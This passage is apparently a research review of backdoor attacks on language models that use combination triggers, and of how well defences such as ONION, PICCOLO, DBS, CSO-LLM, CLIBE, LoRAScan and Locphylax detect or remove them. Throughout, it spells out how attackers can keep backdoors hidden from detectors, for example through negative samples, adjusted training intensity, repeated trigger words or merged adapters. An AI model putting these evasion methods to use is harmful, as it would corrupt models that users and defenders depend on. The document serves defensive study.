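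ONION lowered the success rate by 31 percentage points, which seems to conflict with the detection success rate of 1.92% that Yang and colleagues found for SOS on similar comments. The difference may arise because Sagar and colleagues describe the trigger words as scattered at random positions, where ONION is more likely to detect them. The filter may also have deleted many words, as the fall in clean accuracy suggests. If the trigger had three words, removing each of them only 12% of the time would be enough to produce this result. Sagar and colleagues also had trouble running ONION on comments in other languages, for which GPT-2 gave no usable perplexity.

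They suggest that ONION failed because the trigger words were not rare. But Qi and colleagues found that ONION handled scattered common words about as well as rare ones, which makes this explanation less convincing.

Random changes do damage that clean accuracy doesn't measure. In one example, the synonym method turned "where you want to be" into "where you neediness to be". A toxicity classifier can still classify that sentence, but a translator or a chat assistant would have to work from the damaged text. Changing more of the words lowered the attack success rate to about 10%, and the formula suggests that this requires changing roughly half of the words.

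The defence also does not flag texts that contained a trigger. Sagar and colleagues tested it on only one attack and one dataset, and they say that it offers no guarantee. An attacker who expected the defence could repeat the trigger words. If the defence changed 30% of the words, a trigger of three words would survive intact in about 34% of texts when each word appeared once. If each word appeared twice, at least one copy of all three would survive in about 75% of texts.

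## Why is it hard to reconstruct a combination trigger from the model?

A defender who has only a finished model has no training data to check and usually no triggered text to analyze, but trigger inversion needs neither. The defender picks a possible target output and searches for an input pattern that makes the model produce it when added to clean texts. A pattern that works unusually well suggests a backdoor and gives a first guess at its trigger. In their final report on the US research programme TrojAI, Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. They warn, however, that today's large language models accept so many possible inputs that traditional detection methods have become computationally infeasible.

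The idea of reconstructing a trigger from the model comes from work on image classifiers. Neural Cleanse, an early method, calculates the smallest change that would move all pictures to a given label, and repeats this for every label. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, it is probably the attacker's target. The method finds each change by gradient descent, which means it calculates how a slight change in each pixel would affect the output, adjusts all the pixels a little in the most useful direction, and repeats.

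### Nothing lies between two words

Gradient descent works by making small changes, but there is no word halfway between "cinema" and "window". It also can't work backwards through the table lookup that turns each token into an embedding. A defender can search over embeddings instead, since they are lists of numbers that can change gradually. But BERT's table has only about 30,000 entries in a 768-dimensional space, so almost every point in that space corresponds to no word.

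*PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a TrojAI model with the trigger "immensity". A search of the embedding space found a point that flipped the labels of all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", flipped only a quarter of them. The point itself matched no real word, so nobody could type it, and it gave no hint of the real trigger.

Another option is to fill an empty slot in the text with a mixture of words. If pᵢ is the weight of word i and eᵢ is its embedding, the model receives

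e = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. The weights can change gradually, and a weight of 1 on a single word gives exactly that word. The search may still stop at a mixture such as 30% each of three words, which again corresponds to nothing in the language.

The defender must also guess the target output. A classifier has only a few labels to try, but a backdoor in a text generator could produce any text. When Zhang and colleagues tested inversion on GPT-2, they gave the defender help that a real defender would not have. They revealed that the attacker wanted toxic text and supplied a set of toxic responses to aim for.

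### How many combinations are there?

A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains 450 million pairs and 4.5 trillion triples. If a defender tries each candidate trigger on 20 clean texts and the model can process 10,000 texts per second, testing each word on its own takes one minute. Testing every pair takes ten days, and testing every triple takes about 285 years.

An attacker who wants ordinary words has fewer to choose from. Liu and colleagues estimate that English has about 10,000 common words, which gives 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. At the same speed, testing every pair would take 28 hours, and testing every triple would take more than ten years. For a small classifier, a defender could therefore realistically try every pair of common words, but not every triple.

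A defender could run fewer tests by adding many words to a text at once, because a list of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs. If the defender splits the 10,000 words into 200 groups of 50 and combines the groups two at a time, the resulting 19,900 lists cover every pair. But adding 100 words could change the model's answer for reasons unrelated to the backdoor or stop the trigger from working, so the defender would have to compare the results with those of a clean model.

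### Why doesn't the search get warmer?

Inversion methods avoid trying every possible trigger by building on partial successes. If "Alice" alone activates the backdoor in some texts, a search for one word will find it and then look for words that strengthen the effect. A pair planted without negative samples produces many such partial successes. In the XLNet models described earlier, one trigger word alone caused errors on 64 to 80% of texts.

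Negative samples remove the effect of a single trigger word, so adding "Alice" to a clean text has no more effect than adding any neutral word. Words that naturally suggest the target label, such as "delightful" for a positive review, then look like much more promising trigger candidates. A real trigger word could even rank below average if the model has learned to associate that word with answering correctly.

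Suppose a search ranks 30,000 single words, keeps the best 20, and tries adding every other word to each of them. If the trigger is a pair of words that individually rank no better than chance, one of them makes the top 20 in about one search in 750. The search then succeeds, because the next round tries the missing word. If the trigger has three words and pairs of them also have no effect, one of the three makes the top 20 in about one search in 500. The next round then ranks about 600,000 pairs, only two of which contain two trigger words, and one of those two makes the top 20 about one time in 15,000. The search therefore finds the full trigger about once in 7.5 million attempts.

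In practice, negative training still leaves the model with a small response to fragments of the trigger. In the SOS models for film reviews, these fragments raised the rate of target labels by about 1.7 percentage points over a clean model. This response could in principle guide a search, but many words unrelated to the trigger change the label more often.

### Neural Cleanse against TrojanLM

Zhang and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to text in 2020. Their defender has 100 clean texts and looks for the word that best pushes them to a suspected label:

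w* = the word w that minimises the average of ℓ(x ⊙ w, y_t; f).

Here x ⊙ w is a clean text x with w inserted at a random position, f is the suspect model, y_t is the suspected target label, and ℓ measures how far the model's output is from that label. The objective evaluates one word at a time, so even for a combination trigger it depends entirely on the model's response to a single word.

Zhang and colleagues searched the embedding space from 20 random starting points, taking 1,000 steps. They listed the words closest to each final point and counted a success if a trigger word was among them. The table gives the success rates on toxic-comment classifiers when the ten nearest words are listed. The first column covers backdoors trained on trigger words scattered at random positions, and the second covers those trained on TrojanLM's generated sentences.

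| Model and trigger | Scattered words | Trigger sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, one noun | 75% | 25% |
| BERT, noun and verb | 75% | 19% |
| BERT, noun and adjective | 81% | 31% |
| XLNet, one noun | 88% | 38% |
| XLNet, noun and verb | 13% | 6% |
| XLNet, noun and adjective | 25% | 6% |

For noun-verb pairs on BERT, the search found a trigger word in 75% of cases when the words were scattered through the text and in 19% when they appeared in a trigger sentence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TrojanLM's triggers are harder to reconstruct because of their more complicated logic and the training on negative samples. But the gap is almost as large for single-noun triggers, which involve no combination and no negative samples, so something about the sentence must explain much of the gap.

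A likely reason is that the search tests each candidate by inserting a bare word at a random position, which is how the comparison attack plants its triggers. TrojanLM's models learned the word inside a sentence generated to contain it. If they also rely on that sentence, the bare word has less effect and gives the search a weaker signal.

Comparing pairs with single nouns within each column is a better test of the combination. On BERT, pairs were about as easy to find as single nouns, however they were planted. On XLNet, pairs were much harder to find. Success fell from 88% for single nouns to 13 or 25% for pairs when the words were scattered, and from 38% to 6% when they were in trigger sentences. So the combination may have protected the trigger on XLNet but not on BERT. As in the earlier comparison, the scattered-word models may not have been trained on negative samples, which would matter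 a lot here.

These percentages come from small samples. The single-noun rates cover eight models, one for each combination of four nouns and two attack directions, so 25% means two models. The pair rates are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues counted each of the two trigger words separately, so 19% would mean three words out of 16.

Even a successful search doesn't identify the whole trigger. Twenty end points with ten neighbours each give up to 200 candidate words, and the search doesn't show which is right or what its partner is. If the trigger is a pair, the defender could try all 30,000 possible partners for each candidate in a little over three hours at 10,000 texts per second. If it has three words, the defender would still have to find two more with nothing to guide the search.

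### Searching for several words at once

A search can get guidance from a strict combination if it has a slot for each word. Suppose p is the weight of "Alice" in the first slot, q is the weight of "Bob" in the second, and the backdoor responds in proportion to

p × q.

A small increase in p then raises the response by q times that increase. A search for one word has no second slot, so q is 0 and changing p does nothing. A search with two slots might start with equal weights on all 30,000 words, which makes q 1/30,000. The signal for "Alice" is then faint, but as p grows, the signal for "Bob" grows too. With three slots, the signal for each word starts at 1/900,000,000.

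Real models don't respond in this proportional way. An equal mixture of 30,000 embeddings doesn't resemble any word the model has seen, and the search will probably move first toward words that naturally favour the target label. Still, a search over several slots can in principle find a trigger that a search for single words would miss.

DBS, short for dynamic bound-scaling, is a search of this kind. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, addressed the problem of mixtures that match no word. Each word i in a slot has a score aᵢ, and its weight is

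pᵢ = exp(aᵢ ÷ τ) ÷ (sum of exp(aⱼ ÷ τ) over all words j),

where τ is called the temperature. Take two words with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 their weights are 73% and 27%, and at 0.2 they are 99.3% and 0.7%. DBS begins with a high temperature, so that many words can contribute, and lowers it gradually until each slot settles on one word. If the search gets stuck on a poor answer, DBS raises the temperature again to let it move elsewhere.

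Shen and colleagues tested DBS on more than 1,600 models, roughly half of them backdoored, covering four kinds of attack and seven architectures. It did better than four other methods. This result pools all the attacks, so it doesn't show how well DBS would work on a trigger whose parts have no effect alone.

PICCOLO searches for mixtures of whole words instead of tokens and doesn't try to reconstruct the exact trigger. It inserts an unknown word into sample sentences, adjusts that word's weights over the vocabulary to cause misclassification, and takes the highest-weighted words as likely parts of the trigger. Liu and colleagues expect that these words may not flip many labels, even when combined, so they also test "word discriminativity", which is whether the model is particularly sensitive to the presence of any of them. According to their analysis, backdoored models are unusually sensitive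 to some of their trigger words and clean models are not.

PICCOLO scored about 0.9 at separating backdoored models from clean ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two rival methods scored 0.70 and 0.53. The evaluation covered 3,839 models, 1,932 of them backdoored, from three TrojAI rounds and two other attacks. The triggers included characters, words, phrases, sentences, grammatical structures and paraphrasing styles. Despite its name, the Combination Lock attack uses a secret model's pattern of synonym substitutions as its trigger, such as replacing "almost" with "practically", and not a set of words that must occur together.

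None of the trigger types that Liu and colleagues describe pairs a combination with negative samples for its parts. PICCOLO can detect a phrase without finding all of it, which is an advantage over methods that need the exact trigger, but it relies on the model responding to part of the trigger. A word doesn't have to flip the label on its own, but the model must at least respond differently to texts with the word than to texts without it. SOS trains the model to give the same output in both cases.

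### When the search finds the wrong pattern

The pattern the search finds also depends on which clean texts the defender uses. PICCOLO assumes up to 20 for each label. Many patterns might flip 20 texts, especially if some are lukewarm reviews that one positive word can flip, and a different 20 could lead the search to another pattern. With a fixed trigger, more texts help rule out accidental patterns, because only the real trigger works on all of them.

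Searching across more texts doesn't help against the input-unique attack, because each generated sentence is meant to work only in its own text, so there is no universal pattern to find. Searching each text separately doesn't help either, because a model without a backdoor will also change its answer on a single text if enough words change.

Reese and colleagues describe a related problem, natural Trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data, such as always connecting cows with grass. An attacker can sometimes exploit such a shortcut like a planted trigger, and the report says that natural Trojans blur the line between a flawed model and a sabotaged one. If an inversion method finds one, the weakness is real, but it isn't evidence that anyone tampered with the model.

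### Training that hides the trigger from the search

Good results on a benchmark may also depend on how the benchmark's models were trained. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) first tested the detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from round 9 of TrojAI, half of them backdoored. PICCOLO correctly classified 81% of the backdoored models and 96% of the clean ones, while DBS correctly classified 69% and 83%, respectively.

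They then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and varied how intensely they trained on the poisoned samples. Moderate training used typical settings and stopped once the attack worked 70% of the time. Conservative training used less poisoned data and smaller steps. Aggressive training used larger steps and continued for 200 passes through the data. They tested two datasets, three kinds of trigger (a rare word, a sentence and a grammatical structure) and three detectors, including one that examines the model's weights instead of searching for a trigger. Compared with moderate training, conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations.

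After conservative training, the loss still had a slope for the search to follow, but it was about 5.0 at the true trigger, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. The search might therefore reach the right words without identifying them as a trigger. After aggressive training, the model had fitted the trigger so tightly that the slope almost disappeared over a large area around it. DBS did worse after aggressive training, and PICCOLO did worse after conservative training. With the typical settings, PICCOLO also detected almost none of the moderately trained models on one dataset.

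Yan and colleagues used aggressive training to try to make the model respond to the true trigger and not to its neighbours. Negative samples have the same aim, though Yan and colleagues didn't use them or combination triggers. They also cite a 2023 attack by Zhu and colleagues that adds training examples to make the trigger more sensitive to small changes, which makes it harder for gradient-based searches to find. Negative samples do something similar, so the attack supports the argument that a strict combination would be harder to invert, though it doesn't test this directly.

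### Building the phrase one word at a time

More recent methods have recovered complete phrases by going back to single words and ranking them better. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten copies of FLAN-T5-small to classify film reviews and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" in five of them. Their search ranks every token and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding each other token in every order and again keeps the best 20, repeating this up to a length of three tokens.

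Ranking tokens only by how strongly they push the model towards "positive" doesn't isolate the trigger, because words of praise do this even in a model without a backdoor. Li and colleagues first exclude about 3,000 tokens that the original model strongly associates with each label. They then penalise candidates whose internal representation resembles that of ordinary texts with the target label. With these changes, "seriously" ranked among the top five tokens in all five backdoored models. They report that "Tell seriously" ranked among the top eight pairs in three models, and that the full phrase ranked first or second among the triples in two.

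Much the same group improved the ranking in 2026. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, give each candidate z the score

J(z) = M(z) + λC(z),

and look for the lowest. M is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the target label once z has been added. C measures how far z moves the model's internal state in the direction that leads from ordinary texts of other classes to ordinary texts of the target class. A word such as "beautifully" moves a bad review towards the good ones, so it gets a high penalty. A planted trigger reaches the target label by an unusual route.

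In one model where the attack succeeded every time, "seriously" ranked only 830th by M alone, behind words such as "Effective" and "proficient". The whole trigger ranked 1,892nd among the triples the search considered. With the penalty, "seriously" rose to second place. The low rank by M alone suggests that combination triggers may be hard to recover, because "seriously" ranked below many harmless words even though this model had no negative samples.

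The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, which sorted questions into seven topics. The attacker had inserted "Tell me seriously" into 2% of the data and changed the labels. The test covered ten backdoored and ten clean models, and a detection counted only if the method identified the right target label.

| Method | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged | Trigger tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
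| CSO-LLM | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 30 of 30 |
| Same search without the penalty | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 30 |
| DBS | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 30 |
| PICCOLO | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 30 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to PICCOLO, because Liu and colleagues didn't design it to recover exact triggers and Li and colleagues ran it with different settings from the original. PICCOLO also did far better on two-class film reviews, where it detected seven to nine of every ten Qwen3-0.6B models with this trigger and flagged no clean ones. But CSO-LLM recovered far more tokens, and it stayed ahead on the other models and datasets.

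"Tell me seriously" has three tokens, but it is a fixed phrase, not a strict combination. Neither paper describes negative samples for parts of the phrase. In the earlier experiments by Raghuram and colleagues, "seriously" alone flipped 20.94% of negative reviews to positive in a model with the same trigger. Both searches start from single tokens, so they would fail at the first step if "seriously" looked like any other neutral word.

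A single word from a strict combination might still leave an unusual internal trace that CSO-LLM could rank highly. Negative samples train the model not to change its answer when it sees only one trigger word, but they don't directly train its internal state to ignore that word. The published scores depend mostly on the penalty. With λ at 50, "seriously" scores about 5.8 and "Effective" about 16.6. M can only range from −1 to 1, so nearly all of this difference comes from C, the internal direction. Testing CSO-LLM on an SOS or Composite Backdoor model would settle whether it can detect such a word, and would be more informative than testing it on another fixed phrase.

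The search is also slow, taking 1,400 minutes per model on Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 8 for DBS and 60 for PICCOLO. If the search stopped at three tokens, one pass over the 58,000 tokens it considered took about seven minutes. Testing the pairs alone would take around a year and a half for each label if the search kept every token after the first round so that no trigger word could drop out. Li and colleagues' faster version, which works on embeddings, takes 20 minutes and detects backdoors almost as well, but it doesn't recover the trigger.

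One test attacked the detection method itself, using words of praise as the trigger because the method's penalty pushes such words down the ranking. Both versions of the method still detected most models with the trigger "magnificent", but neither detected any of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". But the backdoor in these ten models was less specific to its trigger. Twenty other positive words, tried one at a time, turned a median of 42% of negative reviews positive, compared with 13% for models with the neutral phrase. ONION, the perplexity filter, also removed both trigger words from the input.

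### Right words, wrong place

These searches usually add all their candidate words in one place in the prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* suggests this is often good enough, since the position of the trigger had very little effect on the models it studied.

A strictly trained Composite Backdoor activates only when its keys are in different fields. Putting "instantly" and "frankly" together at the end of the prompt would have no effect, even though the words are right. The defender therefore has to search over fields as well as words. With two keys and two fields, this multiplies the number of arrangements by only four, but a search that adds words in just one place will fail however long it runs.

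### Reading the trigger out of the model's memory

A model that has memorised its poisoned samples may reproduce them, in which case the defender doesn't have to search for the words. Trigger in the Haystack, a Microsoft scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues presented in 2026, uses this idea. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner gets the model to generate text, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them as possible triggers by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. The defender doesn't have to guess the target output.

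For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. When the target output was insecure code, which varies from case to case, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested.

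This approach could suit combination triggers better than a search does, because a leaked training example contains all the words together. Negative samples might also help the defender. In the SOS recipe, each trigger word appears in five of every seven altered texts, so a defender who could read many leaked texts might notice that "friends", "cinema" and "weekend" recur.

But a scanner that looks for recurring strings would miss three words that appear in a different sentence each time. It would have to count words that occur in the same text, and would then find many innocent pairs that naturally occur together. Testing the candidates also runs into the earlier problem that a string with only two of the three words would have no effect on the output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the scanner may miss variable or context-dependent triggers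 if the attacker has trained the model not to respond to near misses, which is what negative samples do. It reports no separate figure for such triggers.

The model must also have memorised something and be able to reproduce it. BERT classifiers don't write text, and SOS changes only the embeddings of its trigger words, which leaves little room to store whole reviews. Even a text generator may not reveal much. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise on a model whose backdoor responds to people who write obsessively about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It mentioned Harry Potter but lacked the obsessive tone, so it would not have activated the backdoor. The test covered only the first step of the scanner, and the trigger was a manner of writing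 with no fixed words, so the result is weak evidence about "Alice" and "Bob". That trigger is more like the generated trigger sentences, which also have no fixed wording for a model to repeat.

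## Which defences work without finding the trigger words?

Without knowing the trigger words, a defender can also look for other traces of a backdoor or try to remove it by further training. Planting a backdoor usually changes the model's weights, and CLIBE, by Zeng and colleagues, tests the weights of a classifier. A triggered input may also produce unusual activations, the numbers passed between the model's layers. Obidov and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, monitor these activations as prompts arrive. Further training can overwrite the backdoor's target output, and Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, retrain the model with a method called Locphylax.

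| Defence | What the defender needs | What the defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIBE | all the weights, and ordinary text related to the classifier's task | a verdict on the whole model |
| LoRAScan | a trusted base model, access to activations inside an add-on, and 40 clean prompts | a decision to accept or reject each prompt |
| Locphylax | all the weights, clean examples of the task, and the means to retrain | a repaired model, but no verdict on whether it had a backdoor |

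None of the three defences requires a text that contains the trigger. The company that runs the model could use them, but someone who can only send prompts and read the answers could not.

### Pushing the weights towards the target

A backdoored classifier contains a mechanism that can move almost any text to the target label, but it is inactive until the trigger appears. CLIBE tries to activate it by changing the weights slightly. Any classifier will mislabel a few texts if someone adjusts its weights for that purpose, so CLIBE checks whether the same adjustment also moves other texts to the target label. For a classifier of toxic comments, the test works as follows.

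1. The defender takes texts from a general collection and keeps those that the suspect model labels "toxic" with high confidence, for example above 90%.
2. Using at most 80 of these texts, the defender adjusts the attention weights in one layer until the model calls them "harmless". A limit on the size of the change keeps the model from calling everything harmless. The altered layer may also affect only ten token positions per text, which makes it harder to memorise the 80 texts.
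3. The defender runs the altered model on the remaining texts. For each one, the margin is the model's score for "harmless" minus its highest score for any other label.
4. The defender sorts the margins into bins 0.5 wide and computes their entropy, H = −Σ (nᵢ ÷ N) ln(nᵢ ÷ N), where nᵢ is the number of margins in bin i and N is the total.
5. The defender repeats this for every pair of original and target labels, and flags the model if the lowest entropy is below 2.0.

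Low entropy means that the adjustment had much the same effect on each unseen text. A model would be flagged if its margins were spread evenly over seven bins (an entropy of 1.95) but would pass if they were spread evenly over eight (2.08). In one comparison, a backdoored toxicity classifier had an entropy of 1.11 and a clean one 2.89.

Zeng and colleagues measure how concentrated the margins are rather than how large they are, because an attacker can train a backdoor to give the target label with only modest confidence. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a small weight change can expose a backdoored model but not a clean one. The proof covers a two-layer network and artificial data, so the case for CLIBE on real models depends on the experiments.

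### CLIBE's results and false alarms

Zeng and colleagues evaluated CLIBE on 960 clean and 1,080 backdoored classifiers. The triggers were generated continuations, rewrites in a style such as poetry, and rewrites into a fixed grammatical structure. The table shows the share of backdoored models detected by CLIBE and by DBS, the trigger inversion method. Each figure is an average over BERT and RoBERTa models on four datasets.

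| Trigger | CLIBE | DBS |
|---|---|---|
| Generated continuation | 97% | 68% |
| Writing style | 95% | 25% |
| Grammatical structure | 89% | 20% |

The comparison gave DBS an advantage, because Zeng and colleagues chose its threshold after seeing the results but kept CLIBE's at 2.0. CLIBE wrongly flagged an average of 3.4% of clean models, with rates from 0 to 10% depending on the dataset and architecture. CLIBE did less well when the backdoor worked only on texts from one class, detecting 96% of style backdoors, 75% of those with generated continuations and 58% of those with a grammatical structure.

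Zeng and colleagues also used CLIBE to scan 49 popular models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and it flagged three. Two scored about 1.9, just under the threshold, and made few mistakes on triggered test texts, so they were probably false alarms. A false alarm rate of 3.4% would produce one or two among 49 clean models. The third, a toxicity classifier with more than 190,000 downloads in a month, scored 1.1 and mislabelled 96% of the texts with generated continuations. Zeng and colleagues suspect a planted backdoor. The model clearly has a serious weakness, but this test can't show that someone planted it.

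The CLIBE paper tested three ways an attacker who knows about the method might avoid it. The attacker could vary the model's confidence across triggered texts, avoid changing the layer that the defender adjusts, or confine the backdoor to earlier layers. CLIBE still detected at least 97% of models in the last two cases. Varying the confidence helped the attacker somewhat with grammatical triggers, lowering detection to a little over 70% on average.

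### A combination that CLIBE would probably miss

These experiments didn't include combination triggers. Zeng and colleagues class TrojanLM and SOS as attacks that use fixed words, which CLIBE is not mainly meant to detect.

CLIBE is very likely to miss SOS, because SOS changes only the embeddings of its trigger words. The backdoored model processes a text without those words just as the clean model the attacker started from would. This remains true after the defender adjusts the attention weights, because the adjustment is the same for both models. CLIBE would therefore give the two models almost identical scores. A few of CLIBE's texts might contain a trigger word, but SOS trains the model to ignore incomplete combinations. TrojanLM and the Composite Backdoor Attack change much more of the model, so CLIBE might have a better chance of detecting them.

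SOS leaves a trace in the embedding table because it changes the embedding of each of its three trigger words. Lin and colleagues describe an older defence, Fine-mixing, which blends the suspect weights with the original pre-trained ones and resets word embeddings that have changed by a suspicious amount given how common the word is. Requiring three words doesn't protect the attacker from this check, which can find each changed embedding separately and would also reveal the words. An attacker could respond by limiting how far each embedding moves, though this might make the attack less successful.

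CLIBE can also use an incomplete result from trigger inversion. The defender adds the words found by the search to each text before adjusting the weights. On 40 models with long trigger phrases, PICCOLO alone detected 70% and the two methods together detected 80%, both with a false alarm rate of 2.5%. This might also help with word combinations if the search finds some of the words, which is difficult when no word has an effect alone.

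For text generators, the defender must know what kind of output to look for. Zeng and colleagues used a separate toxicity classifier to guide changes to the weights that made the output more toxic. They detected 80 to 100% of backdoored generators with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Detecting a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code would require a different guide.

### Learning what backdoored weights look like

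A simpler way to use the weights is to train a second classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones. Obidov and colleagues describe one such detector, PEFTGuard, for add-ons to language models. It does not have to search for a trigger, but it needs many labelled examples of both kinds of model and may fail on a backdoor unlike those in its training set.

TrojAI's two main approaches to detection were weight analysis and trigger inversion. In their final report of February 2026, Reese and colleagues judged weight analysis arguably the more successful. The programme's text triggers were only single words or short phrases, so its results don't show how well weight analysis would detect a strict combination. A supplier who knew which detector a defender used could also test models against it before release and keep one that passed.

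### Watching for spikes in an adapter

Many people customise a large model by downloading an adapter, a small set of extra weights. In the common method called LoRA, the original weights W₀ stay fixed, and a layer's output for an input h becomes

W₀h + (α ÷ r)BAh.

The matrix A reduces h to r numbers, B expands them again, and α sets the strength of the change. An adapter attaches such a pair of matrices at many places in the model. If the base model is trustworthy, any backdoor must come from the adapter, so Obidov and colleagues look for it in the r numbers that A produces. For each prompt and each place, they compute

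s = M × ln(1 + M ÷ ā),

where M is the largest activation at any token and ā is the average over all tokens. The score is high when a few tokens cause a strong response and the rest do not. With M = 10, it is 6.9 if every token has that value, and 24.0 if the average is 1.

Before using an adapter, the defender runs 40 clean prompts and keeps the 5% of places where the score varies least, because a spike is easier to notice there. For each new prompt, the defender measures how many standard deviations each of these scores is from its clean average, and rejects the prompt if the mean of these distances is too high. This takes one pass through the model, about 30 milliseconds per prompt in the tests.

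Obidov and colleagues tested 75 backdoored adapters for five models, including Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B. The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or add negative remarks. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts and accepted 96.59% of clean ones, while ONION, the perplexity filter, rejected 72.10% and accepted 94.39%. LoRAScan's detection rate depended heavily on which places it monitored, and it caught only 81.24% of triggered prompts when it monitored all of them.

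Of the three defences, only LoRAScan was tested on a combination trigger. A fifth of the triggered prompts (2,495 of 12,475) came from a version of the Composite Backdoor Attack in which the keys had to appear in a set order. Obidov and colleagues pool the results for all five attacks, across which LoRAScan missed about 188 prompts. Even if every miss was a composite trigger, LoRAScan rejected at least 92% of the composite-trigger prompts.

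This is the best direct result so far for a defence that doesn't look for the trigger words, but the tests left out partial triggers and context-fitting trigger sentences. If one key alone produces a spike, LoRAScan would also reject harmless prompts that contain it. Context-fitting sentences might be harder to catch, because a response spread over a dozen words raises the average ā and lowers the score.

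False alarms would also be a problem. Obidov and colleagues set a threshold that should reject about one clean prompt in 1,000 if scores were normally distributed, but it rejected 34 in 1,000. In the earlier example with 100 attacks among 10 million prompts, LoRAScan would reject about 341,000 harmless prompts to stop 98 or 99 attacks.

Obidov and colleagues mention that an attacker could penalise large activations during training to smooth out the spikes, but they don't test this. An attacker could also merge the adapter into the base model before releasing it, which would leave the defender no separate adapter to monitor.

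### Planting known backdoors to remove an unknown one

Locphylax is a two-stage defence that skips detection and tries to repair any model that might have a backdoor. Lin and colleagues presented it in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

1. The defender plants two backdoors with triggers of their own choosing, such as "Make life better", and a harmless fixed answer, "What can I say". An extra term in the training pulls the model's final-layer activations for the two triggers together.
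2. The defender trains the model again, now pairing the same two triggers with correct answers.

The method relies on a side effect of the first stage. Lin and colleagues found that the attacker's trigger also began to produce "What can I say", although the defender had never used that trigger in training. The final-layer activations for the attacker's trigger had moved close to those for the two new triggers, so when the second stage corrects the response to the known triggers, it tends to correct the response to the unknown one as well.

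The main tests used film-review snippets and three triggers: the string "cf", the phrase "Current year 2024" and a long passage from Shakespeare. Before treatment, the attacks succeeded 88 to 100% of the time. The table gives the average success rate afterwards.

| Model | Locphylax | Fine-mixing | Ordinary training on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.88% | 18.73% | 41.47% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.92% | 27.49% | 90.29% |
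| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.42% | 9.42% | 89.58% |
| Average | 4.41% | 18.55% | 73.78% |

Lin and colleagues' 4.41% is thus an average over nine pairs of model and trigger on one dataset, with individual results ranging from 0 to 9.2%. They report an advantage of 28.1 to 69.3% over other methods, but in their table the gap to Fine-mixing is only about 14 percentage points. However, Fine-mixing needs the original pre-trained weights, while Locphylax doesn't.

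Lin and colleagues didn't test a combination trigger. The closest evidence comes from a grammatical structure used as a trigger, which has no fixed words and still worked on Llama-3-8B 23.07% of the time after treatment. So the side effect may be weaker when the attacker's trigger is less like the defender's. A strict combination has fixed words, as the trigger "cf" does, but the model recognises it through some interaction between those words, which the defender's simple triggers may not affect. But the final-layer activations might move together regardless of how the model recognised the trigger. SOS sometimes lost much of its effect under ordinary fine-tuning, which also suggests that retraining could work. Tests should also measure how the model responds to partial triggers, because a repair that stopped the full combination could change those responses.

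Lin and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes the model begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer. Locphylax stopped all of these attacks on two models, though the experiment used only 26 samples. They don't report a test against an attacker who trains the backdoor to keep its activations away from those of other triggers, or to survive the planting of new triggers. Either change would target the side effect the method depends on.

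### Can a backdoor be impossible to find?

Every defence so far can fail, but that doesn't show whether a better one could always succeed. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some backdoors are undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) summarises their two constructions. In one, the attacker edits the model so that it checks each input for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone who can only query the model can't detect this backdoor. In the other, the attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers used to train a simple kind of model, and even someone who can read all the weights can't detect it.

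In both cases the attacker does something other than add poisoned text. Kaneko asks whether poisoned text alone could produce a trigger rule that the attacker can use but no defender can work out, and there is a short proof that it can't.

Let V be the rule, with V(x) = 1 if text x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker labels a set of texts S with this rule and trains a model on them. For any new text, one can then check whether the backdoor fires:

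h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S fires on x, and 0 otherwise.

If the attack works, h agrees with V on nearly every text. Suppose half of all texts are triggered, and the backdoor fails on 2% of those and fires on 1% of the others. Then h disagrees with V on 1.5% of all texts. The attacker's training procedure has therefore learned the rule from labelled examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. This also means that an attacker can't plant a rule by poisoning if no efficient method can learn it from examples.

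Kaneko tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on a single secret position in the list, and the other on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. With 10,000 triggered examples, attackers could plant the single-position rule with 86 to 94% accuracy, and defenders could reconstruct it with 85 to 93% accuracy. For the combination rule, both accuracies stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attackers' models memorised many training examples but learned nothing that worked on new ones.

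### What the proof assumes

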